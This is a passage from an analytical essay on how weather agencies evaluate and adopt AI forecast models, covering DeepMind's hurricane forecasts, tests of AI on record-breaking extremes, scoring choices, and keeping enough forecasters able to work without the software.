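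For storm strength, the official forecast beat DeepMind at every lead time in the eastern Pacific, with an average error of 10.5 knots against 12.9 at three days. In the Atlantic the two were about equal. The contrast between track and strength is even sharper for ECMWF's conventional model, which forecast Atlantic tracks well at four and five days but had little or no skill at predicting strength. Each part of the forecast therefore needs its own approval, as with the storm plumes.

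These averages are based on few storms. The five-day Atlantic figures come from 59 forecasts of no more than about a dozen storms, and consecutive forecasts of one storm tend to have similar errors. Hogsett and Santos warn that the best model often changes from season to season, partly because developers change the models.

In 2026 the centre added DeepMind's model to some of its consensus aids for track and strength. The model now influences even forecasters who never open its output, and its agreement with those aids is no longer independent confirmation.

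Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that by early September the model's track forecasts were more accurate than the official ones in both the Atlantic and the Pacific. The Atlantic result rests on little evidence, because the season's first Atlantic hurricane, Isaias, didn't form until October.

KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias* reports that the center kept its forecast close to DeepMind's and predicted a Category 2 hurricane from the first advisory, when most physics-based models showed a weaker storm on a different track. KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) reports that Isaias reached the Florida Panhandle as a Category 2, as DeepMind had predicted, while conventional models had first pointed towards Louisiana.

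The centre's director, Michael Brennan, said the AI models had been more consistent from one run to the next. Dan Brown, another manager at the centre, told the Straits Times that individual models can "wildly flip" between runs, which leaves specialists to judge which ones suit a given storm. Brown was talking about models in general, so both may be right. Some meteorologists are uneasy about relying on DeepMind because they don't know why its forecasts are right. This matters most when DeepMind disagrees with all the other guidance, because forecasters then have only its past record to judge it by.

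By autumn 2026 DeepMind was strongly influencing some official forecasts, but people still wrote and issued them. The centre is introducing its next model for estimating the probability of damaging winds more slowly, with internal evaluation in 2026, a public experiment in 2027 and operational use in 2028. The slower pace is reasonable because the public sees those probabilities directly, whereas DeepMind's output goes to a forecaster first.

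### Storm guidance in operation and on trial

The Storm Prediction Center, which forecasts severe storms across the United States, uses machine-learning models for tornadoes, wind, hail and wildfires. *Lessons Learned from the Development and Implementation of AI Forecast Guidance* (Harrison, Jirak and Marsh, 2026) reports that problems in developing these products and moving them into operations may have slowed forecasters' adoption of them. An agency should therefore measure both whether a model has been installed and whether forecasters use it. If only a few enthusiasts open the optional guidance, their results don't show how the rest of the staff would do with it as a default.

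The Warn-on-Forecast System, the rapidly updated storm model from the 2022 guidance trial, has also moved up. The National Severe Storms Laboratory's *2025 in a Flash* reports that the National Weather Service received the system in 2025 "in a demonstration capacity", which is short of full operation. Forecasters can now use it on many more days, which is the only way to gather enough live cases.

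The laboratory's main example is a strong tornado in Carter County, Missouri, in March 2025. Forecasters used the system to alert local first responders more than two hours ahead, about ten times the notice a typical tornado warning gives. One success doesn't show how often the system gives an equally strong signal when no tornado follows, and the laboratory has an interest in promoting its work. Alerting first responders was a sensible use of a system on trial, because a false alarm would have kept them on standby for an afternoon, while a two-hour public warning would have disrupted a whole county.

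The laboratory is also developing WoFSCast, an AI version that runs up to ten times faster. Participants in testbed experiments rated its accuracy about the same as the original's. If the agency replaced the original with WoFSCast, the new version should still start at silent running, because two models with equal average ratings can fail on different storms.

### Can AI models forecast records?

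Good average scores are weak evidence of how well a model forecasts the worst days. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues tested this in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (*Science Advances*, 2026). For every point on a global grid and every calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperature and the strongest wind between 1979 and 2017, the AI models' training period. They then looked for later values that broke those records. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020 alone, although neighbouring grid points often recorded the same event.

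Over all days, three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, were mostly more accurate than HRES, ECMWF's leading physics-based model. For record-breaking weather, HRES was more accurate at almost every lead time. The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be. Their errors grew almost in proportion to how far the weather exceeded the old record, as if that record loosely capped their forecasts. They also tended to fail on the same events, so agreement between two of them is weak evidence that a forecast is right.

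Scoring only the days when a record occurred never penalises false alarms, so it rewards a model that predicts records too often. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues therefore also scored the cases when the forecast exceeded the record, and HRES still did better.

The most informative of several replies is by Biegert and colleagues, and Zhang is an author of it too. They compare HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and a newer AI model, Aurora, on forecasts from 2022. HRES tended to win when they scored only the days with records, but the AI models generally won on scores that also count false alarms. The table applies two of the scores to an invented record of 40°C, where lower is better.

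| Forecast | Actual temperature | Squared error, record days only | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38°C | 42°C (missed record) | 16 | 4 |
| 42°C | 38°C (false alarm) | 0 | 12 |

The first score leaves out the false alarm, and the second penalizes it three times as heavily as the miss. The AI models mostly missed records, while HRES mostly raised false alarms, so their ranking depended largely on the choice of score. An office that considers a missed heatwave worse than a false alarm would reject the second score's weighting.

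Biegert and colleagues also found that the difference came mainly from miscalibration. The AI models were about as good at telling which days would be more extreme, but they forecast the wrong temperatures. An office can partly correct this, for example by preparing a warning for 40°C whenever the model's forecast reaches 38°C. But Zhang and colleagues found that the errors grew with the margin by which a record was broken, so a correction learned from narrowly broken records may be too small for the worst heatwave.

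The other replies test probabilistic models, which give a range of outcomes. GraphCast and Pangu-Weather give a single forecast, and their training rewards values near the average of the possible outcomes, which are rarely extreme. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) found that probabilistic models beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on extreme heat over land, including records, in every region and at every lead time examined. The result also held when forecasts were checked against weather station measurements. *Beyond the record* (2026) reports a similar advantage across most variables and lead times.

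The original finding therefore holds for the models and scores it used, but not for AI forecasting as a whole. Both probabilistic studies are new, and other groups have had little time to check them. An agency should require a separate test on extreme weather before each promotion to a higher level of automation, and should choose the score beforehand, based on the harm that misses and false alarms cause. None of this work covers tornadoes or hail, which are far too small for a global grid to represent.

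### Reasons to lower the level

People are most likely to overlook the need to lower the automation level when a sensor changes, because the software stays the same. The National Severe Storms Laboratory is developing phased-array radar as a possible replacement for the current national network. The tornado algorithm TORP flags rotation when the shear measured by today's radars exceeds a fixed threshold. A radar with finer resolution could measure stronger shear in the same storm and trigger more detections, so TORP would have to return to silent running until its developers had checked the threshold.

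A new model version needs the same treatment. By September 2026 Google was running WeatherNext 3, an experimental successor to its hurricane model, and the older model's 2025 scores don't automatically carry over to it. The agency should run both versions side by side for a while and keep the old one ready to restore. NOAA says its AI models supplement its physics-based ones, which is wise because the AI models were trained largely on data that the physics-based models helped produce.

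Even if the software itself is unchanged, a new region or a changing climate can expose it to conditions its training data didn't cover. Moving storm software from Oklahoma to Florida is an obvious change, so an agency can require a local trial first. Warming is harder to act on because it has no start date. One practical approach is to track the share of days on which the software's inputs fall outside the range in its training data. If that share doubles, the office should check the software's scores for those days separately.

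Scores can also drift for no known reason, and this is slow to detect when events are rare. Suppose the software has been catching 80% of events, and a region has 25 events every three months, so the software should catch about 20. If the office investigates whenever the software catches 16 or fewer, chance alone will trigger an investigation in about one quarter out of 20. But if the true rate has fallen to 65%, the rule will trigger an investigation in any one quarter only about half the time. The office could also count near-misses, such as warnings that went out just before the hazard arrived, which are more frequent and may reveal a drift sooner.

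Overrides often reveal a problem before the scores do. The office should ask forecasters to choose a reason for each one, such as wrong motion or a bad radar scan, and track the share of proposals overridden without a clear reason. If that share rises from 5% to 15%, forecasters may have noticed a problem they can't yet describe, or they may just dislike a new screen. The rise is a reason to investigate and to delay raising the level of automation. If the overrides turn out to be right, it is also a reason to lower the level.

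The last reason to lower the level is that fewer forecasters can do the work without the software. Every stage above optional guidance depends on someone being able to take over, and an office can lose those people even while the software works perfectly. An office should therefore set a minimum number of forecasters on each shift who have recently passed a test without the software.

### When there aren't enough forecasters

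That minimum is hardest to keep when an agency is short of staff, which is also when automation looks most attractive. The National Weather Service lost more than 500 people in the first half of 2025 through dismissals, buyouts and early retirement. Some offices stopped staffing the night shift, and some launched fewer weather balloons. In August 2025 the agency got permission to hire about 450 people, but new forecasters need time to learn to issue warnings alone.

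The case for automating in such a period is serious, because if nobody is on duty at 3 am, the alternative to software may be a forecaster at a neighbouring office who is covering two areas at once. Automation can also save time without changing any warning. Hogsett and Santos describe software that finds tropical waves, the weak disturbances from which many hurricanes grow, much faster than people can by hand.

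But this software was trained on maps that experts drew. If they stop drawing maps, nobody will have new ones to check or retrain it with. Missing weather balloon data causes a similar problem, because AI weather models start from the same estimate of the current atmosphere as physics-based models. A staff shortage can therefore make the software worse just as the agency begins to rely on it more.

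The greatest danger is that the agency makes the shortage permanent. In the earlier workload example, each storm took three minutes of every ten by hand and one minute with a machine-drawn outline. In each ten-minute period, twelve storms therefore require 36 minutes of work by hand, which takes four forecasters, but only 12 minutes with the software, which takes two. Suppose the office cuts the shift from four to two because the software has worked well for three years. If the software then fails during an outbreak of twelve storms, two forecasters can handle only six by hand, and the other six go unwatched.

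An office can then no longer realistically lower the level of automation, even when there are clear signs that it needs to. Neighbouring offices can take over warnings for some of the storms after a local fault, but if they use the same software, a bad update will overwhelm them all at once.

The agency also cannot fix this quickly by hiring. Recruits who start now will learn with AI guidance already on the screen, so they will not be able to take over unless their training includes unaided work.

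An agency that must automate because of a staff shortage can limit the damage by starting with tasks that people can easily take back, such as assembling text, and automating the decision to warn last. It should also set an end date for the software's extra authority, perhaps one year away. The person who approved the increase would then have to show that enough forecasters can still work without the software, or lower the level of automation while there are still people to take over.
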